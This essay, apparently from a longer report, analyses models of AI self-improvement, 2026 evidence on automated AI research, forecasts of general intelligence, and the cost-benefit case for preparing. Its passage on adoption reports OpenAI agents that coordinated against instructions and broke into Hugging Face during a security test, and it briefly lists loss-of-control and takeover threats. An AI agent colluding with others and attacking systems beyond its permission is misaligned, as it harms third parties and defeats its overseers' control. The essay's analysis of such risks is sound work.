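Economists who study innovation have a model that shows when such feedback speeds up and when it fades. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured for instance by how much research an AI can do with a fixed amount of computing power. The model sets the rate of improvement, dS/dt, proportional to

E^λ × S^(1−β)

where E is research effort, λ is the gain from more effort, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, doubling S doubles the effort, so E is proportional to S. The growth rate of S, which is dS/dt divided by S, is then proportional to S^(λ−β). Chan and colleagues define r as λ/β. If β is 1, which is close to their average estimate, the growth rate is proportional to

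S^(r−1)

When r = 1, the gain from extra effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, so S grows at a constant percentage rate. Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below.

Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1), so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. This factor is 0.87 at r = 1.2 and 1.15 at r = 0.8. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

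| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 20.9 months | 12 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 41.8 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| Total for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20.2 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. Something would slow the process before then, but the formula could still be accurate over a very large range of capability.

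The acceleration is hard to see at first. After two doublings at r = 1.2, which take almost two years, growth is only about a third faster than at the start, and noise in the measurements could hide the difference. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone can see progress accelerate. Progress can also be fast without self-amplifying feedback, for example because researchers were already very productive.

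Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill provide the main estimates of r, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. Their 90% intervals are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so r could easily be below 1 in two of the three areas. Chan and colleagues average the central values, start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, and find that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

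That calculation uses an average λ of 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord notes that λ is normally at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. With λ set to 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. The uncertainty about r matters much more than this difference, because if r is below 1, the speed-up never happens.

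The estimates of r could be too high or too low. They come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. They also mostly exclude improvements made after pretraining, and including these would raise r. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research effort by counting paper authors. Acceleration after full automation seems somewhat more likely than not on these figures, provided that nothing outside the model hinders it.

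### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is computing power. Researchers test ideas by training models, and better software does not supply more chips. Chan and colleagues say that the limited evidence points against a software-driven explosion if larger models need proportionally larger experiments. If small experiments are enough to predict what will work in large models, the shortage of chips matters much less. Nobody has good data on which is true.

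Some improvements also help only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is the computing power used in training and A is the quality of the algorithms. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000 until T increases too.

Experiments also take time. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and in the r = 1.2 column of the table, every doubling after the eleventh takes less time than that. Ord shows that growth cannot head for infinity by a fixed date unless the time needed to go once round the loop, which he calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero. A fixed three-month cycle would still allow extremely fast progress, since even one doubling per cycle is a 16-fold gain in a year. Companies can also improve an existing model without training a new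 one, though it is unclear how much improvement this allows.

Physical work can also slow progress. New chips depend on manufacturing and construction that take years, and research in fields such as biology often has to wait for real-world results. Local people can also block new data centres. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects after local opposition, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

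Part of the research may be hard to automate. Suppose that building a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Making that one 100 times cheaper reduces the total cost from 2 units to 1.01, so efficiency can at most double, however good AI gets at that process. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress speeds up and is then held back by the part that AI cannot yet do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a small example, in which the engineers who had to review Anthropic's code became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it.

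General intelligence could also lag behind an acceleration in AI research. The feedback loop needs only the abilities used in AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues show that these could accelerate while broader abilities did not. AI might become very good at making code run faster, which a computer can check in seconds, but improve only slowly at running a hospital department. It would then be superhuman at AI research without being generally intelligent. The delay could still be short if this AI found out how to make models learn on the job.

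### What the 2026 evidence shows

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. Chan and colleagues report that the horizon at first doubled about every seven months, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure as roughly four months.

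These differences become large when projected forward. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. If the horizon doubled every seven months from there, it would reach about six working weeks by mid-2028. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about ten months of work by then, and if it doubled every three months, about four years of work.

METR's trend is good evidence of fast, continuous growth on tasks that testers can specify and mark, but weak evidence of feedback. The faster doubling since 2024 could come from other advances, such as training models by reinforcement learning to reason at length. METR has also reached the limit of its current tasks. Anthropic reports that METR described Mythos Preview as "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new ones. Until METR has longer tasks, it could miss either a jump or a slowdown.

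Anthropic has tried to measure the feedback more directly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its index rates research and development work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude "leads", which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains as completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none was at AL5.

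According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated they were. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The rise is so large that some of it is probably real, but nobody outside the company has checked the 26% figure.

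The index measures who does the work, which is only weak evidence of how fast research goes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible, because if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the feedback is to sustaining itself. In their data, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index. They assume that each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, a 4.5-point gain must therefore at least double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

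To see whether AI was doing this, they looked at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. There was no clear evidence of a productivity gain when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have produced a roughly ninefold gain. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining but that the feedback is getting stronger.

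This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, but they also list a newer estimate that efficiency grows tenfold. If that is right and effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% is enough to pass it. Other possible errors would make the threshold less likely to have been passed. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Research effort may also have grown much faster than threefold, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI rose 100-fold in six months. "Probably not yet" is a reasonable reading, but the calculation cannot support much confidence in it.

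Chan and colleagues agree that the threshold has not been reached but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, which gives them inside knowledge and perhaps also a reason to believe it will work.

### Whether slow adoption would prevent sudden change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the speed of social change depends more on adoption than on invention. A laboratory can develop a method in months, but companies then have to turn it into products, and the organisations that buy them have to retrain staff, rearrange work and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

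Electricity is their main precedent. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half of American factories' mechanical power until about 1920. At first, many owners just replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work.

Recent business surveys fit this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

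The reply is that AI research depends very little on adoption elsewhere, because an AI company can use a better model to help build the next one without persuading a hospital or a bank to change anything. In the basic model that Cunningham and colleagues use, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration does not depend on AI's effect on the wider economy. The rapid rise in Anthropic's index is consistent with this reply, though the figures are rough.

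This is a good answer on how fast AI could improve, but it doesn't counter most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about society. Hospitals would still take years to reorganise around a new AI, even if it arrived within a month. Slow adoption could also slow the research, because AI companies need customers, or investors who expect customers, to pay for chips.

Some effects do not depend on adoption, however. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test instead coordinated and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face was affected even though it had not adopted the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger for jobs and productivity than for attacks, which need only one party to act.

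### Past jumps in technology

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed 37 technological trends in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). She found ten events that each brought more progress, on at least one measure, than another century of the earlier trend would have. They include the atomic bomb and the first transatlantic telegraph cable.

The atomic bomb is probably the clearest case. The one dropped on Hiroshima weighed about 4.4 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, more than 3,000 times its own weight. No chemical explosive is much more than twice as powerful as TNT by weight. But physicists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and discussed it openly in 1939, and they achieved a controlled chain reaction in 1942. The public saw none of the later steps because governments had made the work secret. The bomb was a real jump in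 explosive power, but nearly everyone outside the project also learned of it late.

Grace's survey shows that large jumps happen, but not how likely one is in AI. The researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so ten in 37 is too high a rate for technology in general. Many of the jumps were also in one narrow quantity, such as the length of the longest bridge. Generality involves many abilities, and a jump in all of them at once would be more surprising.

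World population is a better precedent for self-reinforcing growth. Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. In Kremer's account, more people produced more ideas, and better technology supported more people. This pattern corresponds to r = 2 in the simple model.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to about two thousand years of population estimates, and calculated that the population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Their data showed no flattening, but annual growth peaked at around 2% later in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, mainly because people began to have fewer children. Anthropic likewise sees no flattening in AI progress so far and considers a stall unlikely for that reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic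 says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

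## What being unprepared could cost

Nobody can yet show whether general intelligence will arrive suddenly, so an argument for preparing has to work without that knowledge. The usual one has three premises and a conclusion:

1. General intelligence may arrive with less warning than protective measures need.
2. An unprepared arrival could cause a very large or irreversible loss.
3. Some measures that people can take now would reduce that loss.
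4. Some preparation is therefore worthwhile before anyone is certain that general intelligence is coming.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a detailed version of this case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not by 2100 and could easily start in the next ten years, but they would prepare even if the odds were lower. They compare preparation to home insurance, which people have to buy before they see signs of a fire.

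Preparing for general intelligence, like buying insurance, can cost more than it is worth. It is justified only if the measures are cheap enough relative to the loss they are likely to prevent.

### When preparation is worth its cost

Let p be the chance of an unprepared sudden transition, L the loss it would cause, f the share of that loss that preparation would avert, and C the cost of preparing. Preparation is worthwhile if

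p × f × L > C

Suppose the loss would be 10,000 (in billions of dollars, say), and preparing costs 10 and averts 5% of it. Preparation then saves 500 if the transition happens, so it breaks even when p, the probability of the transition, is 10/500, or 2%. If p is 10%, the expected benefit is 50, five times the cost. If p is 1%, the expected benefit is 5 and the money would do more good elsewhere.

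| Assumptions | Break-even p |
|---|---|
| C = 10, f = 5%, L = 10,000 | 2% |
| Preparation averts only 1% of the loss | 10% |
| The loss is 1,000 | 20% |
| The loss is 100,000 | 0.2% |
| Preparation costs 50 | 10% |

Estimating f is probably harder than estimating p, although people argue most about p. Nobody has tried any of these measures on a general intelligence, and a plan that seems plausible may avert nothing.

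The same test applies to each further increase in spending. If a second 10 would avert another 1% of the loss, it is worth spending only if p is above 10%. The argument therefore supports some preparation even at fairly low values of p, but not an unlimited amount.

### How large the loss could be

MacAskill and Moorhouse list several ways a very fast transition could go badly. People could lose control of AI systems, a small group could use AI to seize a country, or cheap new weapons could appear before anyone had a defence against them. In each case, technology would speed up while human decisions mostly would not.

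They illustrate this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If history had run ten times as fast, the 13-day crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. His view is a good reason to think speed makes serious mistakes more likely, though it doesn't show how much AI would speed events up.

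Human extinction is a poor threshold for deciding which catastrophes to prevent. A 2025 study by the research organisation RAND, discussed in Breakthrough Journal, ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people. The Breakthrough Journal article, which is sceptical, argues for concentrating on catastrophes with a plausible pathway, especially ones in which people misuse AI.

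A rough calculation shows how much the argument depends on extreme losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts from May and June 2026. In it, experts estimated the chance by 2050 of an AI-related catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median estimate was 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

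A catastrophe of that size would kill at least 830 million people, so the four-point difference between slow and rapid progress corresponds to about 33 million expected deaths. If rapid progress has only a 5% chance of happening, and preparation would prevent only 5% of those deaths, preparation would still save about 83,000 lives in expectation. A $10 billion programme would then cost about $120,000 per life saved. Governments of rich countries often approve road-safety measures that cost far more per life saved.

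This calculation gives no weight to future generations, so the case for some preparation does not depend on how much they matter. It does depend on the experts' numbers being roughly right. If the true difference were a hundredth as large, the programme would cost $12 million per life saved and look much less attractive.

### Waiting for better evidence

Waiting lets people design measures for the systems that companies actually build, and it avoids wasting money and effort if the danger never comes. But a measure that takes three years to put in place will not be ready in time if the warning comes only one year before the danger.

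Suppose, as before, that preparing costs 10 and saves 500 if a sudden transition happens. A government can prepare now or wait for a clear sign. For simplicity, suppose the sign comes before every transition and never otherwise, so a government that waits spends the 10 only if a transition is coming. Let q be the chance that the warning is at least as long as the lead time, which is the time from deciding to start a measure until it works.

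With p at 5%, preparing now has an expected net benefit of 5% × 500 − 10 = 15. The expected net benefit of waiting is 5% × 500 × q − 5% × 10 = 25q − 0.5, so waiting is better only if q is above 62%.

| Chance of a sudden transition (p) | Net benefit of preparing now | Waiting is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5 | 22% |
| 5% | 15 | 62% |
| 20% | 90 | 92% |

Someone who thinks a sudden transition is unlikely can therefore reasonably wait, even if the warning may well be too short. Someone who puts the chance of one at 20% should wait only if they are almost certain of getting enough notice. Real signs are also ambiguous and sometimes false, which makes waiting less attractive than it looks here.

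How long the lead time is depends on the measure. These ranges are rough judgements:

| Measure | Lead time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning | 6 months to 2 years | Agencies must agree who is in charge, then train and rehearse |
| New evaluations | 6 months to 2 years | Testers must build tasks and time skilled people doing them |
| National or regional law | 2 to 6 years | Drafting, negotiation, and a delay before duties apply |
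| Technical safety research | 2 to 10 years or more | The problem may turn out to have no good solution |

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and one of the enforcement powers that the institute's forecasters discuss took effect in August 2026, more than five years later. Technical research can take even longer. In 2013 researchers showed that tiny changes to a picture could make an image classifier misidentify it, and more than a decade later nobody had a complete defence.

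Institutions can also be slow during an emergency. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason was a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Changing a rule like that before an emergency takes very little effort.

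The forecasting website Metaculus offers a rough estimate of warning time. In October 2026, its users' median forecast was that superintelligence would arrive 28 months after the first "weakly general" AI, with a range of about 8 to 117 months. If governments treated the weaker system as their warning, in 28 months they could prepare an emergency plan and new evaluations, but not pass a law that took as long as the AI Act. In eight months, they could complete very little that they had not already started.

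Recent progress has also surprised people who follow it closely. In mid-January, Planned Obsolescence made predictions for all of 2026. By early March, its prediction of how long a software task AI could complete was already clearly too low (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened in April, in which experts predicted that the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed in May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos.

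Such surprises make short warnings more plausible. But both concern software tasks, which AI companies have worked particularly hard on, so they are much weaker evidence about general intelligence.

### Whether a clear signal will come

Waiting also assumes that people will recognise a warning when they get one. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that they probably will not. He begins with an experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Only 10% did so when they were with two people who ignored it and were secretly working for the experimenters.

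The students who were with others had the same evidence of fire, but they did not want to look foolish. Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?* quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that an alarm lets people leave without embarrassment because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky expects no event to do the same for general intelligence. He expects each new system to be impressive and respectable people to keep disagreeing about what it means.

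He adds that important technologies have often seemed decades away, even to scientists, five years before they arrived. This is true of some, but it leaves out technologies that seemed decades away and still do. Some AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s also made the opposite mistake, expecting human-level machines far too soon. The examples show that experts can miss an imminent arrival, but not that an arrival is usually imminent when experts don't expect one.

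The events of 2026 partly support Yudkowsky's social argument. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents received far less media attention than the later resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who predicted a catastrophe. The break-in was better evidence of what AI systems can do, but the resignation was easier to react to because someone with inside knowledge was openly saying that people should be afraid.

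But the social barrier is lower than it was in 2017. Heads of AI companies now discuss catastrophic risk in public, so a politician who raises it joins many respected people who already do. The greater obstacle may be that voters care more about other issues. In Gallup polls that the newsletter cites, only about half a percent of respondents name AI or advancing technology as the most important issue.

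MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. An agreed trigger would remove some of the social problem, because officials could act on it without having to be the first to panic. But a trigger at 50% may leave less time than most of the preparatory measures need if the indicator rises as fast as Anthropic's index of AI-led research work, which went from under 1% to 26% in six months of 2026.

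### What forecasters expect

The best-known forecasts differ by decades, partly because they are about different events:

| Forecast | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% chance before 2100; if it happens, median 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 |
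| Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, August 2026 | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | A "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a fairly modest set of tests | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | A general AI that passes much harder tests, some involving robotics | Median November 2030 |

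The institute's definition is demanding because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation, limits cost, and requires most of the panel to agree that the system exists. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a median of 2047, close to the experts' 2050.

The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when a company could automate its programming, a much narrower milestone that AI could reach while still being bad at managing people or learning a new job. Its dates also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it.

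One of the group's methods extrapolates the date of full automation from AI's effect on programmers' productivity. Its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers at leading AI companies twice as productive, and that the gain (the productivity factor minus 1) doubles every five months. He puts full automation at a factor of about 20. The gain must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If the present factor is only 1.2, the highest figure in a METR study that Kokotajlo cites, the same method gives May 2029. METR believes its study understated the effect because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

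So the starting estimate matters less than it might seem. The more doubtful assumption is that the gain will keep doubling at the same rate until people have no programming left to do.

For its stronger question, Metaculus requires a system to convince expert questioners that it is human. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the system must also have a high level of expertise in various fields and be able to assemble something like a car from instructions. An AI could therefore do all office work better than people and still not meet this definition.

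These dates are also unstable. The Decoder's article, now several years old, reports that the median on the stronger question had moved from 2057 to 2031 within a year. That median was mid-2030 in February 2025 and June 2033 in October 2025, then moved back to November 2030, according to the page of the related question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. FutureSearch examined whether several prominent forecasters had also moved to later dates in 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026.

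None of these forecasts is an estimate of p, because a system could arrive after years of clear warning, or suddenly but in a world that has prepared. To get p, the chance of arrival must be multiplied by the chance that it is sudden and the chance that people are still unprepared. On the institute's figures, the chance of general intelligence by 2039 is about 80% × 25%, or 20%. If the chance that the arrival is sudden is 20% and the chance that people are unprepared is 50%, p is 2%, the break-even value in the first example. For someone who puts the chance of arrival by 2039 at 80% and each of the other two chances at 50%, p is 20%.

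Even people who have studied the question can therefore easily disagree about p by a factor of ten. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in the institute's expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. They also found that the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies predicted.

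The 23% that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* gave for "rapid" AI progress by 2030 should not go into the formula as p. Experts had predicted what share of the panel would later say that the world looked most like that scenario. Readers took the figure as the scenario's probability, and the institute corrected its description. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* had earlier criticized the survey for giving respondents only three scenarios to choose from.

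### What preparation would consist of

The third premise depends on there being actual measures to take. MacAskill and Moorhouse first address the argument that a well-behaved superintelligence could solve all the later problems and a badly behaved one would make them irrelevant. On that view, the only thing worth doing now is to make sure AI systems do what people intend.

They agree that some work should wait. Searching by hand for new drugs has little lasting value if AI will soon search much faster. But some dangers could come before AI can help with them. A group that used moderately capable AI to seize a government would control any more capable AI that came later, and would have no reason to use it to restore democracy.

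Some opportunities for agreement also disappear if countries wait. Two countries that do not know which of them will build superintelligence first might both agree to share its benefits, since a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources is worth more to most governments than a 20% chance of all of them. Once one country has built it, that country has much less reason to sign. Even an agreement signed beforehand would be difficult to enforce, because the winner might also have little reason to keep its promise.

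Many of the proposals are ordinary administrative work. Governments could change procurement and confidentiality rules so that officials working on sensitive subjects can use the best models, and train those officials before a crisis. Companies could decide in advance what a model should do if, for example, a president orders it to help with something that may be unconstitutional. Researchers could build AI tools that check claims and make forecasts for decision-makers.

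They also recommend "if-then" commitments, in which a company or government promises to take a specific precaution if a test finds a specific dangerous ability. Until then, the cost is mostly designing and running the tests. This is a good way to handle uncertainty about p, because most of C is spent only if the danger starts to appear. It works only if the test detects the ability early enough and the precaution is ready by then.

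Other proposals, such as legal rights for digital minds and rules for settling space, are more speculative. Space law may be more urgent than it looks, since countries could agree on a new treaty within a few years and the main existing one has lasted almost 60 years. But these measures would do little about a sudden transition in the near future, and including them makes the whole programme easier to dismiss.

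### The Mars comparison and other objections

The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Motherboard's *It's Way Too Early to Be Afraid of a Superintelligent AI* quoted him in 2015 and agreed, arguing that AI systems of the time could not use what they had learned on one task for another, and that almost nobody was seriously trying to build a general system.

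Overpopulation on Mars is a problem that can wait because it would develop slowly and visibly. A colony of 1,000 people growing by 3% a year would need more than 450 years to reach a billion. The comparison with general intelligence therefore works only if general intelligence would also come with a long and obvious warning, which is the point in dispute.

Motherboard's objection was reasonable in 2015 but is hard to defend now, because its two reasons no longer hold either. Language models do use what they learn on one task for another, and several of the world's best-funded companies say they are trying to build AGI. The article, by a graduate student in AI, allowed that there might be a pressing need to prepare once the prerequisites for general AI became a serious and fruitful line of research.

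Motherboard also claimed that nobody can prepare for a machine whose design is unknown. This is partly right about technical research. Suppose a method for controlling language models would avert 5% of the loss, but there is a 40% chance that general intelligence will work so differently that the method is useless. Then f is 3%, and the break-even p rises from 2% to 3.3%. This higher threshold is a reason to demand more from technical projects but not to abandon them.

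Many other measures hardly depend on the AI's design. A government can decide who has the authority to shut down a data centre without knowing what it is running. Better protection against computer break-ins and faster vaccine production would help whether the attacker used a language model, some future kind of AI, or no AI at all.

A more serious objection is that p is guesswork. Big Technology calls the risk of AI killing everyone "completely unquantifiable" and says that adding a percentage only makes a guess look mathematical. Metaculus forecasts give this objection some support. Users put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%, but there is little reason to trust that number, because a forecaster who predicts extinction can never get credit for being right.

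The break-even calculation, however, requires knowing only whether p is above or below some value, such as 2%. At that value, the first measures are worth paying for whether p is 5% or 20%. When estimates fall on both sides of the break-even value, the decision depends on their average. If two equally credible experts put p at 0.5% and 10%, the average is 5.25%, so preparation is worthwhile even though the lower estimate alone would not justify it.

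A government that refuses to estimate p and does nothing is still acting as if p × f × L were less than C.

The arithmetic fails when people make L enormous. If L is a thousand trillion, because it includes all the people who might ever live, a p of one in a trillion is enough to justify spending 10. Almost any project could pass that test, even two projects with opposite aims, because nobody can rule out a one-in-a-trillion chance that either would prevent a disaster. The calculation is useful only if L is within a defensible range and p is based on some evidence about how the disaster would happen. The case for modest preparation meets both conditions, but the formula cannot establish a case that needs a tiny probability and an astronomical loss.

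The strongest objection is that bad preparation can make things worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their measures can conflict. A single national project for all advanced AI development might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also give whoever ran it extraordinary power. Helping one country build a large lead could give it time to be careful, or it could make its rivals race harder. They also suggest that speeding up some AI progress now could make later growth less abrupt, but this would be a serious mistake if the theory were wrong.

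A small side effect is enough to cancel a measure's benefit. Suppose p is 5% and the loss is 10,000, so the expected loss is 500. A measure reduces the loss by 5%, to 9,500, but also provokes a rival, which raises p to 5.5%. The expected loss rises to 522.5, so the measure has made things worse even before counting its cost. A rise in p of about a quarter of a percentage point would have cancelled the gain.

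This is a strong reason to begin with measures that nobody can easily use to gain power or speed up AI development, such as independent testing, staff training and emergency plans. Governments can also cancel these measures if they prove unnecessary. A proposal to centralise AI development or to win a race needs much better evidence, because its possible harm is about as large as its possible benefit.

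### Pandemics as a test case

The COVID-19 pandemic tested the argument for preparedness in public health. AI as Normal Technology describes a report published in 2019, a few months before the outbreak, by a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank. The report warned of a "very real threat" from a fast-moving respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. Adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year.

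At 2019 population levels, $1 to $2 per person comes to roughly $8 billion to $15 billion a year. Five percent of the world economy was then about $4.4 trillion. If preparation averted a tenth of that loss, it would save $440 billion in a severe pandemic. It would then pay for itself if such a pandemic came every 29 years at the higher cost, or every 55 years at the lower. This counts only the economic loss. Preventing a tenth of the deaths would also save 5 to 8 million people.

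Governments mostly did not act, even though the case was strong, the measures were cheap, and the warning was explicit. At least 11 high-level panels and commissions had made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of them. Even after COVID-19, they funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main cause is that voters reward politicians for relief after a disaster but not for preventing one.

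The pandemic record suggests that a government waiting for a clear sign about AI may not act when the sign comes. The q in the earlier calculation therefore has to include the chance that officials use a warning as well as the chance that they get one. The record also weakens the idea that better forecasts would solve the problem, since uncertainty about p did not delay pandemic planning.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this argument for pandemics and cyberattacks but reject it for superintelligence. They think AI makes existing risks worse and that extinction warnings are sincere but wrong. Even on their view, some preparation for AI is worthwhile, because better disease surveillance and computer security reduce the damage from pandemics and cyberattacks whether or not anyone ever builds general intelligence.

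The comparison fails in three ways. Severe pandemics have happened repeatedly, so historians can estimate how often they come, whereas AGI has never arrived. Doctors also know that vaccines, isolation and protective equipment can work against diseases, which makes f much easier to estimate for pandemics. And doctors can detect an outbreak from sick people and laboratory tests, while experts would probably argue for months after a new model's release about whether it was AGI.

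The other big difference is that most pandemics start without anyone intending them, while a general intelligence will exist only if people build it. This could make AI either easier or harder to prepare for. Governments could delay its development or set conditions on it, which they cannot do with a natural virus. But the people building it stand to gain money and military advantage, and some research that makes an AI system more controllable will also make it more useful to them.

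## The harm present systems do, and the case for dealing with it first

Existing AI systems cause documented harm in at least four ways. A system can repeat a wrong decision thousands of times, help a user who wants to hurt someone, react to other fast systems in ways nobody planned, or act outside the permission its developers gave it. The losses cited in the argument for preparing for general intelligence are all estimates, because no sudden transition has happened yet.

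### Four kinds of documented harm

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to give each application for childcare benefit a risk score, and officials checked the applications that scored highest. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International investigated the system in 2021 and found that officials received no explanation of a high score, so they had little basis for suspicion beyond the score itself.

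The government initially counted about 26,000 parents whom the authority had wrongly treated as fraudsters, and the count has since risen. The authority ordered many of them to repay tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet promised each victim at least €30,000, or at least €780 million for those 26,000 parents, and then resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The model was only part of the cause. Officials applied the benefit rules so strictly that a missing signature could cost a family its whole allowance, and some investigations began with suspicion of a childminding agency rather than a risk score. An unbiased model would have spread the same harsh treatment more evenly. But bias in a model affects far more cases than bias in one official, because the model is used on every application in the country.

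Scale also causes problems when police use face recognition. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, and police compare a picture of a thief with 10 million photographs. They should expect about ten false matches, and if the thief is not in the collection, every match will be an innocent person. The Boston Globe reported that Randal Quran Reid of Atlanta spent nearly a week in jail after a face-recognition system wrongly linked him to purse thefts in a state he had never visited.

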